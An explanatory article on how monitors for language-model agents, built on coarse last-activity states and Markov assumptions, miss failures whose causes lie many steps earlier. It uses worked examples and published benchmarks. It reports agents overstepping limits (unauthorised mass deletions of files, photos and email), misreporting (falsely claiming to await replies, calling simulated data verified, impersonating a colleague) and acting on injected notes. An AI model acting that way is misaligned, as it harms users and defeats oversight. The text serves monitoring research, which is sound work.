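# Why monitors built on coarse states miss agent failures with distant causes

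## Agent traces, coarse states and monitors

A software agent built on a language model is a program in which the model chooses one action at a time and receives the result before choosing the next. Companies and individuals use them to repair software, fill in web forms, answer customers and tidy up computers. Each run leaves a record, often a long one, and many automatic failure detectors start by summarizing it. They label each step, group the steps into a few recurring states such as "searching" or "editing", and assess the run by how often it passes through each state and what happens there. This method takes little computation and predicts many failures well. But the summary drops most of the order of the steps, and some failures depend on that order. For example, a step that would otherwise have been harmless can do damage because the agent skipped a precaution fifty steps earlier.

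### What a run leaves behind

A language model only produces text. Software called a harness turns it into an agent. According to Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the harness processes inputs, handles the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request to do something outside the conversation, such as running a command or looking up a reservation. The model uses the result to generate its next action, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished, a budget runs out or something crashes.

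The trace is the ordered record of all this. Anthropic includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it, and also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory". OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* gives nearly the same list. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a less detailed definition, which is enough for calculation, and treats a trace as a sequence of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. The paper's traces vary a good deal in length. Those from SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, average 87 steps, while the median trace from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, has five.

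A trace can end with a report of success even though the task has failed. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this failing silently. The agent stops too early, raises no error and answers fluently.

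*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Any one of those turns looks sensible enough when read alone, but the agent made its mistakes earlier.

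### From steps to coarse states

Hardly any two raw messages are the same, which makes them hard to count, so a detector of this kind gives each step a short label, called its activity. Cho and colleagues assign these labels with fixed rules. If a message contains a tool call, the label is the tool's name. Otherwise, their program looks for a tag that describes the action, then for a recognisable command. If it finds neither, it uses the message's role and type. For SWE-agent, they sorted 175 commands into seven categories and added the message type, which gave 24 activities. Their twelve datasets have between 6 and 42 activities each.

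A much smaller agent, which tidies files, has three activities. *Check* means listing a folder or opening a file, *backup* means copying the files to a safe place, and *delete* means removing some of them. Its one rule is that a deletion is acceptable only if a backup came before it. For simplicity, we assume that one backup covers every file the agent might later delete.

Labelling already loses information. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relates a developer's account, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, of a coding agent that cleaned out a test folder, followed links inside it to the developer's working files and deleted those too. The agent deleted about 7,300 files it was meant to delete and 48,218 it was not. A label that records only "delete" covers both groups, and the order of the labels cannot separate them, though a richer label might.

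Grouping the labelled steps into states also loses information about earlier steps. An abstraction is a function that maps detailed steps or histories to a smaller set of labels or states, and a coarse state is an abstract state that stands for many different histories. Cho and colleagues use about the simplest abstraction, the last-activity merge, which treats all histories that end in the same activity as one state. In their illustration, a trace runs user, search, edit, search, execute. The two searches become a single state, although one precedes the edit and the other follows it.

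For the tidying agent, this gives four states, one for the start and one for each of the three activities. After ten steps, the agent could have followed any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of activities, which the merge sorts into three states. The states and the observed moves between them form a finite-state machine, a diagram of which activity can follow which.

Merging histories by last activity is one of several options. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns its step labels through training, so quite different actions can share a label if that helps to predict failure. It merges histories only when their estimated risks are similar. Its states are still coarse, because many histories share each one.

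After a run, a detector can compute per-state features, which are numbers that describe what happened in one coarse state during that run. Suppose the tidying agent takes ten steps (six checks, one backup and three deletions), and one of the deletions returns an error. The visit frequency of *delete* is then 3/10 and its error rate is 1/3. Cho and colleagues compute visit frequency, message length, error rate and timing for each state and feed them to a classifier. This might work because failed and successful runs can differ on these features. In SWE-smith, a collection of coding runs, the error rate in the file-editing state is 0.31 for failed runs and 0.12 for successful ones.

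### Warnings and post-mortems

A monitor is a procedure that reads a trace and scores or flags likely failure. The most useful monitors do this during the run. Huang and colleagues compare such a monitor to a cockpit alarm, and the stored trace to an aircraft's black box.

After each step, Huang and colleagues' monitor uses only the task and the steps so far, known as the prefix, to compute a risk score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a set number of further steps. With the number set to three, the monitor predicts imminent failure, and with no limit it predicts failure at any later point. It raises an alert when the score first reaches a threshold, which they set on successful runs to allow about 10% false alarms. In one failed run, where an agent was trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone, the first alert came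 at step 13 and the verdict of failure came only at step 20.

Diagnosis starts with a finished run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it aims to determine whether the agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. Failure attribution, one branch of diagnosis, looks for a single step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the task as finding the one early decision, among dozens or even hundreds of steps, that introduced the error. The usual target is the decisive error, the step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one. Wang and colleagues also look for the origin of the fault, the earliest step that deviated in a way that led to the failure. This origin can come before the decisive error.

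The terminology is not settled. Naagarajan and Streif use "monitor" for both kinds of procedure, and many failure predictors, including the main classifier of Cho and colleagues, score a run after it has ended. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) distinguishes online prediction from retrospective analysis of completed runs.

For distant causes, though, the more important difference is access to the past. Someone diagnosing a finished run from the full trace can reread step 4 once step 60 looks suspicious. A monitor that kept only a coarse summary of step 4 can't recover the missing details, whether it works during the run or after it, so its designer has to decide beforehand which facts about step 4 might matter later.

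### The Markov assumption

Much of the statistical work on coarse states relies on the first-order Markov assumption, a simplification far older than language-model agents. It holds that the next step depends only on the current state, not on how the process reached that state.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) introduce the idea with words in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. A bigram model predicts the next word of a sentence from the preceding word alone. Counting what followed every earlier occurrence of the whole sentence so far is impractical, because people keep producing new sentences and even the entire web is too small to contain enough matches. In a collection of questions about restaurants, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model estimates the probability of "want" after "i" as 827/2,533, or about 0.33.

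The same counting works for activities. Suppose recorded runs of the tidying agent contain 100 checks, and another check follows 50 of them, a backup follows 25 and a deletion follows 25. The estimated probabilities after a check are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Under the Markov assumption, the chance of a deletion after a check is 1/4 whether or not the agent has made a backup. A careful agent might delete far more often once a backup exists, and these counts would average its behaviour before and after the backup.

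With the last-activity merge, the current state is the last activity, so the model of Cho and colleagues is in effect a bigram model over activities. This simplification leaves so few states that each has many observations, which makes the estimated probabilities reliable.

### Cross-entropy and AUROC

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts a trace. If the model gave probability p to the step that happened, the surprise of that step is −log₂ p bits. A step with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, a step with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a step with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. The cross-entropy of the trace is the average surprise of its steps.

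Suppose every run of the tidying agent starts with a check, and half of all backups are followed immediately by a deletion. With the probabilities above, the steps in the run check, check, backup, delete have probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Their surprises are 0, 1, 2 and 1 bits, so the cross-entropy is 4/4 = 1 bit per step.

Cho and colleagues used the measure to see how much the current state helps. Across five datasets, a model that used only the frequency of each activity needed an average of 2.44 bits per step. Conditioning on the current coarse state reduced this to 0.93. This is roughly the difference between choosing among five or six equally likely activities at each step and choosing between two. Agents' behavior is surprisingly routine, which partly explains why coarse states are useful at all.

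The figure is for predicting the next activity, whereas a monitor has to predict failure. A monitor may treat an unusually surprising run as suspicious, and the monitor built by Cho and colleagues includes several features that measure surprise. But if an agent often skips the backup, skipping it is not surprising, and a run can have low cross-entropy throughout and still destroy the files.

A monitor is meant to separate failing runs from passing ones, and AUROC measures how well it does so. It is the probability that a random failing run gets a higher risk score than a random passing run, with ties counted as half. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of passing runs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*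 credits the equivalence between this area and the ranking probability to Hanley and McNeil.

Suppose three failing runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two passing runs score 0.5 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one failing and one passing run. The failing run has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A monitor whose scores are unrelated to failure has an AUROC of 0.5, and *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* stresses that this holds whatever the balance between the two classes. The accuracy of such a monitor can vary with that balance. In the SWE-agent data of Cho and colleagues, 84.3% of runs fail, so a monitor that flags every run is 84.3% accurate. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because it gives every run the same score and so every pair of a failed and a successful run is tied.

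AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over all failures. Suppose a monitor ranks 90% of failing runs above every passing run but can't distinguish the other 10% from passing runs better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which most people would call excellent. If the failures it misses share a cause, such as a missing precaution early in the run, the AUROC won't show it.

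### Two runs of the tidying agent

The rule about backups also applies to real incidents. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* reports that Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent to organise his wife's computer and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. By his account, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs while trying to rename things. He could begin to retrieve them only because Apple's iCloud keeps removed files for 30 days. The same deletion would have done more harm without that copy.

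In an acceptable run, the imaginary agent checks the folder, makes a backup, checks that the copy is complete, deletes the old files, and checks the folder again. In an unacceptable run, it checks the folder, deletes the old files, checks what remains, makes a backup of that, and checks the copy. This backup comes too late to protect the deleted files.

Both runs contain three checks, one backup and one deletion, so counting activities cannot distinguish them. The step just before the deletion doesn't distinguish them either, because it is a check in both runs. In the acceptable run, the backup is one step further back, but it could be forty steps back, with only routine checks after it. A monitor must therefore retain some information from earlier steps to tell the two runs apart.

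## Failures whose cause lies many steps back

For the tidying agent, the fact to remember is whether a backup exists. Suppose the agent checks the folder at step 1, makes a backup at step 2, checks files for the next 39 steps and deletes the old ones at step 42. The deletion is acceptable. If the agent instead runs another check at step 2 and every other step stays the same, step 42 is the same command on the same files, but it breaks the rule.

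This is a long-range dependency: whether a step is a failure depends on an event many steps earlier, given everything in between. To put it exactly, write the trace as x₁, x₂, …, xₜ and let V be the verdict on the last step, either "acceptable" or "failure". The verdict depends on step i if there is some replacement xᵢ′ for which

V(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₜ) ≠ V(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₜ)

with every other step held fixed. The distance is t − i, which here is 42 − 2 = 40. No particular number of steps makes a distance long. In practice it matters how the distance compares with the monitor's memory. A monitor with a window of w steps, counting the current one, loses the event once the distance reaches w.

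The replacement also has to produce a trace that could have happened. Suppose that at step 30 the agent lists the parent folder, and the listing includes the backup copy. That listing could not appear in a run without a backup, so we can't remove step 2 and keep the listing unchanged. A monitor that reads the listing needs to look back only 12 steps, because step 30 shows again that the backup exists. A monitor that keeps only the label "check" for step 30 still has to look back 40 steps, because the label doesn't record the backup.

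The test concerns the verdict, whereas research on the causes of failures often examines what the agent would have done. *REFLECT*, a method for locating errors in finished traces, picks a suspect step, patches it, replays the run and checks whether the outcome changes. The later steps can also change in the replay, so an early error can turn out to be the cause of a failure even without a long-range dependency, because each step after it may look wrong on its own. A long-range dependency can also exist without an early error, as when the early event is a sensible instruction and the agent's only mistake is the late step that violates it.

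### Long runs, slow declines and early errors that show at once

A long run need not contain a long-range dependency. An agent can work correctly for 300 steps and then fail because it mistypes a file name in the last one. Wang and colleagues define a long task by whether its outcome depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions, rather than by its number of steps. The run in which an agent renamed its account "Alex Turner" has 201 logged events, 98 of them agent actions. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent.

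In a slow decline, the agent's steps get gradually worse, and no single early event is responsible. Per-state features are fairly well suited to this case because the error rate rises in the states the agent visits. A monitor can recognise the bad steps as they occur.

Errors do cluster, but often more abruptly than in a gradual decline. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents on software tasks got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On computer-use tasks the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A Markov chain with two states, "correct" and "wrong", reproduces these numbers, and a burst of errors in it lasts 1/(1 − 0.404) ≈ 1.7 steps on average for software and 1/(1 − 0.581) ≈ 2.4 for computer use. So the figures alone show only that whether a step is wrong depends on the previous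 step. They may even overstate that dependence, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, and pooling them with easy tasks would create a gap even if no error caused another.

An early error is easier to catch when it shows at once. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, includes one in which an agent changes a medical record to show a positive COVID-19 result. The tool's reply marks the entry as unverified and lists a conflicting negative test. The wrong entry might do harm much later, but a monitor could catch the error from this reply alone.

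### Instructions broken late

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent began wiping the inbox anyway, and that she had to run to the computer and kill its processes. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page more cautiously states that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

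Yue blamed context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows this limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded in compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Yue said that the method had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She wasn't certain that this was the only cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. The press reports all rely on her account and screenshots.

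The first deletions are long-range failures, because they would have been acceptable if Yue's original instruction had been permission to delete old mail and the messages in between had stayed the same. The later deletions are at most partly long-range failures. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and sent two more orders to stop by 6:03, so from then on a monitor needed to remember only the last few messages. Yue does not say in her statement how many steps came between the original instruction and the first deletion.

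*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreates the situation in an experiment. The agent receives the same kind of instruction and obeys it at first. After compaction, the user asks it to continue, and it deletes emails without approval, ten of them in one example session.

That leaves open whether the trouble comes from shortening the history or from losing the instruction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the two by comparing three conditions across five models and four domains. Agents never lost control, in the study's sense, when they had the full history or a compacted history that kept the constraints. When compaction left the constraints out, the rate of lost control rose substantially in every model. Whether each condition had 100 runs per model or 100 in total, a rate of zero in this sample is compatible with a small risk in practice. But the contrast is strong evidence that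 an agent can work from a short summary that keeps the constraints.

Agents can also lose track of constraints without any compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) contrasts its finding that compaction removes a constraint outright with work that attributes a gradual loss to diluted attention in long conversations. The difference matters for repairing the agent but not for the verdict, since the agent's deletion violates the instruction in both cases. A monitor also has to keep its own record of the instruction, because without Yue's message it can't recognise the first deletion as a violation, even if the agent still has the message in its context and is ignoring it.

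### False beliefs and dormant content

An agent can also pick up something false from a web page, a database or a message and act on it later. In a trace from Li and colleagues, an agent has to decide whether to fund a British company. The company's record contains a fabricated fraud alert and a note recommending that the agent proceed without verification. The agent looks up the company's accounts, then sends a message refusing the funding because of the alert. The same lookup and refusal would have been justified if the alert had been genuine.

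In this case, only the accounts lookup comes between the record and the refusal, but an agent could hold such a belief for much longer. The suspicious note also reveals the forgery. If a false record looks exactly like a true one and nothing later contradicts it, the trace of the failing run is identical to that of a sound run. A longer memory would not help the monitor then, and it would need to check the record against another source.

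*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a longer gap. At step 2, a coding agent tried to move into a project's repository. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent took the lack of output to mean that it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message came 21 steps later, at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the directory was not a repository. Most of the commands in between would have been fine in the right directory.

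At step 6, the agent asked Git for the name of the current branch and again got no output. This was a possible clue, because the command normally prints a name inside a repository. A monitor that checked for the missing name could have raised the alarm 17 steps before the error message, but not one that recorded only that a terminal command appeared to succeed.

Harmful content may also have no effect until a later event triggers it. Suppose the tidying agent opens a text file at step 3 that contains an instruction to remove the archive folder at the next clean-up. The instruction has no effect until step 40, when the agent removes the archive along with its usual deletions. The same deletion would be acceptable if the user had included that instruction in the original request, so the monitor has to record both the instruction and its source.

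Li and colleagues deliberately create delayed risks by having a planning program divide the trace into two episodes. The "setup" episode creates something reusable, such as a permission or an identifier, and its messages stay in the conversation history. The "exploit" episode must depend on that permission or identifier. At a step marked as drawing on the context, the planner is instructed to use earlier tool outputs or permissions and not to introduce a new trigger.

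In one trace, an agent creates a group called "Tier 2 Support", receives its ID, and then configures a forum. Later, the user asks it to remove someone from "the support group" and unassign all active tickets. The agent passes the ID from the setup to a deletion tool without confirming anything. The tool deletes a membership and queues 14 tickets for unassignment. The early steps became dangerous only because of the later request.

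This design is less useful for testing a monitor's memory than it first appears. The safe and unsafe versions of a delayed-risk run share their earlier context and differ at the late step, where the agent either acts on the risk or refuses, verifies or otherwise neutralises it. A monitor might therefore tell many of these pairs apart just by noticing a refusal. The backup test instead changes the early event and keeps the late step the same.

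The runs are also short, averaging 9.01 turns. The benchmark has 1,000 of them, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. Its labels apply to whole runs rather than steps, so they don't show how far the setup is from the exploit. Five reviewers checked every run and corrected only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which suggests that the labels are fairly reliable. But a language model generated the traces, and Li and colleagues warn that the distribution of these traces may differ from that of traces from real agents.

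### Totals and open obligations

Sometimes no single early event causes the failure. In another run from Li and colleagues, the user asks an agent to fetch 500 contacts and verify every email address. The request includes an injected note to ignore cost warnings. The ledger shows a fee of 2.50 per verification, so verifying all 500 would cost 1,250.

The trace contains no spending limit, but if there were one of 1,000, the first 400 verifications would use it up exactly and the 401st would exceed it. If any one of those 400 were replaced with a free step, the 401st would be acceptable. Whether the 401st is acceptable therefore depends on all of them, including the first, which is 400 steps back if each verification takes one step. The last verification is no worse than the first, so this isn't a slow decline. To detect the problem, a monitor has to keep a running total, but it doesn't have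 to remember the individual payments.

An agent can also open an obligation and never close it. The renamed "Alex Turner" account is an example: according to Wang and colleagues, the agent never restored its original name. At any point during the 81 turns of waiting, it could still have done so. The omission became final only when the run ended. If the agent had searched the user directory instead of renaming the account, and had then waited in just the same way, there would have been no name to restore. (The run would have failed even so, because the agent never obtained the code.)

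When an agent fails by omitting an action, checking each action as it occurs won't reveal the failure. A monitor can detect it only at the end of the run, or at a deadline if there is one, by checking what the agent has left undone.

### How early failures begin

Several studies have measured how far back failures start, although they used different end points. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. For each run, an annotator read the whole trace to find the origin of the fault, then filled in a 38-field form covering how the fault spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it and how anyone responded. The annotator had to link each step named in the form to a specific place in the trace.

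The annotator was itself a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and Wang and colleagues have no figure for its agreement with human annotators on the same task. They did compare its results with existing human labels of the decisive error in 88 of the runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them. Claude put the origin later than the human label in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Because the two sets of labels measure slightly different things, the comparison offers some reassurance but is not a proper validation.

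In those 88 runs, the origin came a median of 18% of the way through. The symptom followed a median of 5.5 steps later, but a few very long gaps, the longest 126 steps, raised the mean to 17.9. The median gap was 18 steps for Magentic-One, in which one agent directs several specialists through long tasks, and 5 for CaptainAgent, whose runs were much shorter. Wang and colleagues excluded seven traces of more than 200,000 characters, which may have removed some of the longest gaps.

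Many of these failures were detectable well before the symptom appeared. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace already contained evidence against the error, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

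This makes the case for long memory weaker than the raw distances suggest. If an agent is still repeating its mistaken belief when the contrary evidence arrives, a monitor can compare the two without going back to where the belief began. But the monitor has to read the content of the messages, because a coarse state for "tool result" would discard the contradiction.

Noticing a problem didn't usually solve it either. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by replanning or retrying, but none of these responses completely removed the mistaken state. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying belief.

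Zhao and colleagues had a larger sample and more human involvement. They studied three kinds of harness and seven models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and obtained 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 of which failed. A language model drafted the annotations, then two people independently reviewed every failed run and settled the final labels. The reviewers' agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

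Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each failed run. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Lock-in, their term for the point after which the agent never recovered, came at about step 12. In runs that showed a visible sign of failure, the first sign came at about step 16. They conclude that signs of failure typically emerge around ten steps after the error.

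That conclusion is uncertain because it relies on the difference between two medians rather than the median gap within a run. The medians for decisive error and lock-in are about five steps apart, but the median gap between them within a run was only one step. The typical delay before a visible sign might likewise be shorter or longer than ten steps.

A run can still succeed after an early error. Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. The main difference seems to be whether the agent used the information available. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal before it was too late, compared with 37% of failed runs. A monitor that records an early error therefore has to record the repair too, or it will raise false alarms.

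The causes that Zhao and colleagues found overlap with the kinds of dependency described above. Agents acted on an unverified assumption in 30.7% of failures and neglected a stated requirement in another 14.9%. These shares don't show how many of the failures were long-range, since an agent can ignore a requirement one step after reading it.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave a separate language model 2,659 partial traces from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and asked whether each run had already passed lock-in. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had when it was given only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it was also given the core requirements. For failures in which the agent had neglected a requirement, the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. So a monitor that could read the steps still missed nearly all of these failures when it lacked an instruction from the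 start of the run. It missed most of them even with the instruction, so memory was only part of the difficulty.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest distances. It contains 1,140 failed runs with human labels for the earliest decisive step. That step came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and more than 100 steps before it in 28.4% of cases. Finding the step automatically remains difficult. However, these distances can overstate how far back a monitor needs to look, because a run can continue long after the failure is obvious. If an agent makes its mistake at step 10, gets an error message at step 11 and keeps trying until step 60, the distance is 50, but a monitor at step 11 would have needed to look back only one step.

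None of these distances was measured with the intervening steps held fixed, so we can't use them to estimate what share of failures is truly long-range. When errors or contrary evidence are visible in the middle of a run, a monitor needs less memory than the measured gap suggests. It needs more when the agent has forgotten an instruction. For example, if an annotator marks Yue's first deleted email as the decisive error, the measured gap is close to zero, even though the verdict depends on a much earlier message.

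*Error Trace Regression* proposes a statistical way to find the root-cause step. The method learns what healthy runs look like and gives each step an anomaly score that measures how far it departs from them. It uses this score and the step's position to estimate the probability that the run is heading for failure. According to the abstract, the estimator is provably consistent if the model's assumptions hold, meaning that it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows.

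On three benchmarks (ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop), the paper reports a sensitivity of 0.81 for identifying root-cause steps. A baseline that uses the log-probability of each step reached 0.47, and evaluation of the final outcome reached 0.23. The median error in locating the step fell by 4.1 steps. The abstract doesn't give the rate at which the method wrongly flags steps as root causes, and without it a sensitivity of 0.81 is hard to judge. The abstract also doesn't report measured distances between cause and symptom, though it gives an illustrative example of an error at step 3 that corrupts the next fifty steps.

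Relying on anomalies may also limit what the method can find. In the tidying agent's failing run, the early event is that the agent ran a check when it should have made a backup. Checks are this agent's most common action, so that step would probably get a low anomaly score.

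## Failure detectors built on coarse states

The tidying agent's missing backup is hard to detect because an ordinary check took its place. Many other failures are much easier to see. An agent in trouble often repeats the same edit, gets one error after another or stops without submitting anything, and a detector can detect these signs without remembering what happened forty steps earlier. The best evidence for such detectors comes from Cho and colleagues, who predicted failure on nine datasets using machines with 10 to 43 states.

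### Building the machine

After labelling the steps, Cho and colleagues store all the runs in a prefix tree, in which each node stands for one exact history. Two runs share nodes until their histories first differ. Suppose the tidying agent has produced three runs:

- check, backup, delete
- check, delete
- check, check, backup, delete

The tree has eight nodes, one for the start and seven for the distinct histories. It preserves the full order of the activities. "Check, delete" and "check, backup, delete" are separate nodes, so a monitor could treat the first as a violation and the second as acceptable. But the tree grows with almost every new run. In the SWE-agent data, 82% of runs follow a sequence of activities that no other run follows, so there is nothing to compare most long histories with.

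The last-activity merge reduces the eight nodes to four states: start, check, backup and delete. The same holds for any dataset. If there are |A| activities, the machine has

|Q| = |A| + 1

states, one for each activity and one for the start. The program adds up the counts as it merges. In the example, a backup follows a check twice, and a deletion follows a check once. Both kinds of deletion, with and without a backup, now belong to the same state. Finally, the program discards any move that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of a state. With thousands of runs, this mostly removes one-off digressions. Three runs are too few for this step, which would remove even the move from one check to another, so we leave it out of the example.

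The merged machine accepts more sequences than the tree does. In the example, where all the moves remain, it can follow "check, check, check, backup, delete", although none of the three runs took that path. This is useful because most held-out runs (those kept back for testing) contain a sequence that never occurred in training. Cho and colleagues measure replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow. On held-out runs it was at least 0.997 for every dataset. The machine is still fairly strict about order, and it rejected every random sequence they tried and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps they had shuffled.

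The machine is more tolerant of missing steps. When the researchers removed a single activity from held-out customer-service runs about phone problems, the machine could still follow 39% of the altered runs to the end. They did not examine whether the missing steps would have mattered to the customer, but a skipped backup is this kind of omission.

Across the twelve datasets, the machines have 7 to 43 states and take 1 to 110 milliseconds to build. In the abstract on the ICML website, Cho and colleagues call the machine "provably minimal", but their full paper proves only the formula above, which is a weaker claim. If two activities allow exactly the same next activities, merging their states would give a smaller machine that accepts the same sequences.

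### From states to a risk score

Replay fitness predicts failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Failed runs, like successful ones, consist of ordinary moves. The useful information is in how often a run visits each state and what happens there, so the classifier receives the per-state features introduced earlier: visit frequency, message length, error rate and timing.

It also receives five features that measure surprise. In the earlier example, the steps of the run "check, check, backup, delete" had surprises of 0, 1, 2 and 1 bits. The average is 1 bit and the maximum is 2 bits. The lowest transition probability is 1/4, which in this case is equivalent to the maximum. Average surprise rises from 0.5 bits in the first half of the run to 1.5 bits in the second, a drift of 1 bit. The last feature is the share of highly surprising steps, which is 1/4 if "highly" means more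 than 1.5 bits.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Cho and colleagues used 200 trees, trained them on 80% of the runs and tested them on the other 20%. The three tau2-bench datasets contain customer-service conversations, and AgentNet and OSWorld contain desktop computer tasks.

| Dataset | Task | States | Held-out AUROC |
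|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web tasks | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | safe use of tools | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop tasks | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | software repair | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop tasks | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | software repair | 10 | 0.703 |

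These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, and they don't seem to depend on a lucky split of the data. When Cho and colleagues repeated the test on many splits of the training runs, the standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.031 on the eight datasets of real runs. Results were less stable on SWE-smith, which is synthetic and has only 500 runs, with a mean of 0.636 and a standard deviation of 0.060. They left out a tenth labelled dataset, a collection of smartphone tasks, because each run ends with an activity called either "complete" or "incomplete", so the classifier could have predicted the outcome from the last step alone.

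The features also transfer between language models to some extent. On the three tau2-bench datasets, classifiers trained and tested on runs of the same model averaged an AUROC of 0.877. When the training and test runs came from different models, the average was 0.786, though individual pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.99. A company that replaces its agent's model might therefore keep some of its detector's accuracy, but it would need to test this first.

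Many safe runs in ATBench differ from their unsafe versions by a late refusal or verification. This probably changes the length of messages and the choice of tools, so the classifier may have scored 0.894 on this dataset by detecting those changes rather than the delayed risks themselves.

On SWE-agent, the machine's per-state features predicted failure only slightly better than all the sequence features together, with a held-out AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.793. Six statistics of the whole sequence, such as its length and how much it loops, gave 0.782. Under the last-activity merge, the visit frequency of a state is the frequency of an activity, which can be computed without the machine. These activity frequencies alone gave 0.694, though with a simpler classifier, logistic regression. The main advantage of the per-state features is probably that they connect errors and message lengths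 to particular activities. An error while editing may mean something different from an error while searching.

By Cho and colleagues' own definition, two traces with identical activity counts but different orderings end up in distinct states only if their last activities differ. They wrongly omit this condition when they write that such traces end up in distinct states. Both runs of the tidying agent described earlier end with a check, so they end in the same state.

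They also offer a theoretical argument for using surprise. Suppose one table of transition probabilities describes successful runs and another describes failed ones. For each step of a new run, the detector divides the probability under the failure table by the probability under the success table, then adds up the base-2 logarithms of these ratios. If deletions follow 1/2 of checks in failed runs and 1/4 in successful runs, each move from a check to a deletion adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit of evidence for failure. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more failures than a threshold on this total.

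The guarantee relies on the Markov assumption and on correct probabilities. A failure that depends on an event forty steps earlier can violate the Markov assumption. The guarantee also covers only the information in the activity labels. On SWE-agent, a score of this type reached an AUROC of 0.626, compared with 0.813 for the per-state features, though the two were almost equal on SWE-smith. In practice, the errors and message lengths seem to matter more than the theoretically optimal use of the labels.

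All these scores are for finished runs. A logistic-regression version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.657 using only the first tenth of each SWE-agent run, 0.726 using the first half, and 0.773 using the whole run. It's encouraging that some of the signal appears so early, but a live monitor can't tell when a run is a tenth or halfway done, because the run's length isn't known until it ends.

### Why fewer states can help

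A detector with fewer states has more observations of each one. The SWE-agent training runs contain roughly 100,000 steps, so a detector with 25 states has an average of about 4,000 observations per state. RPNI, an older algorithm for learning automata, produced 59,510 states from the same runs because it had no examples of impossible traces to justify merging states, which left an average of fewer than two observations per state.

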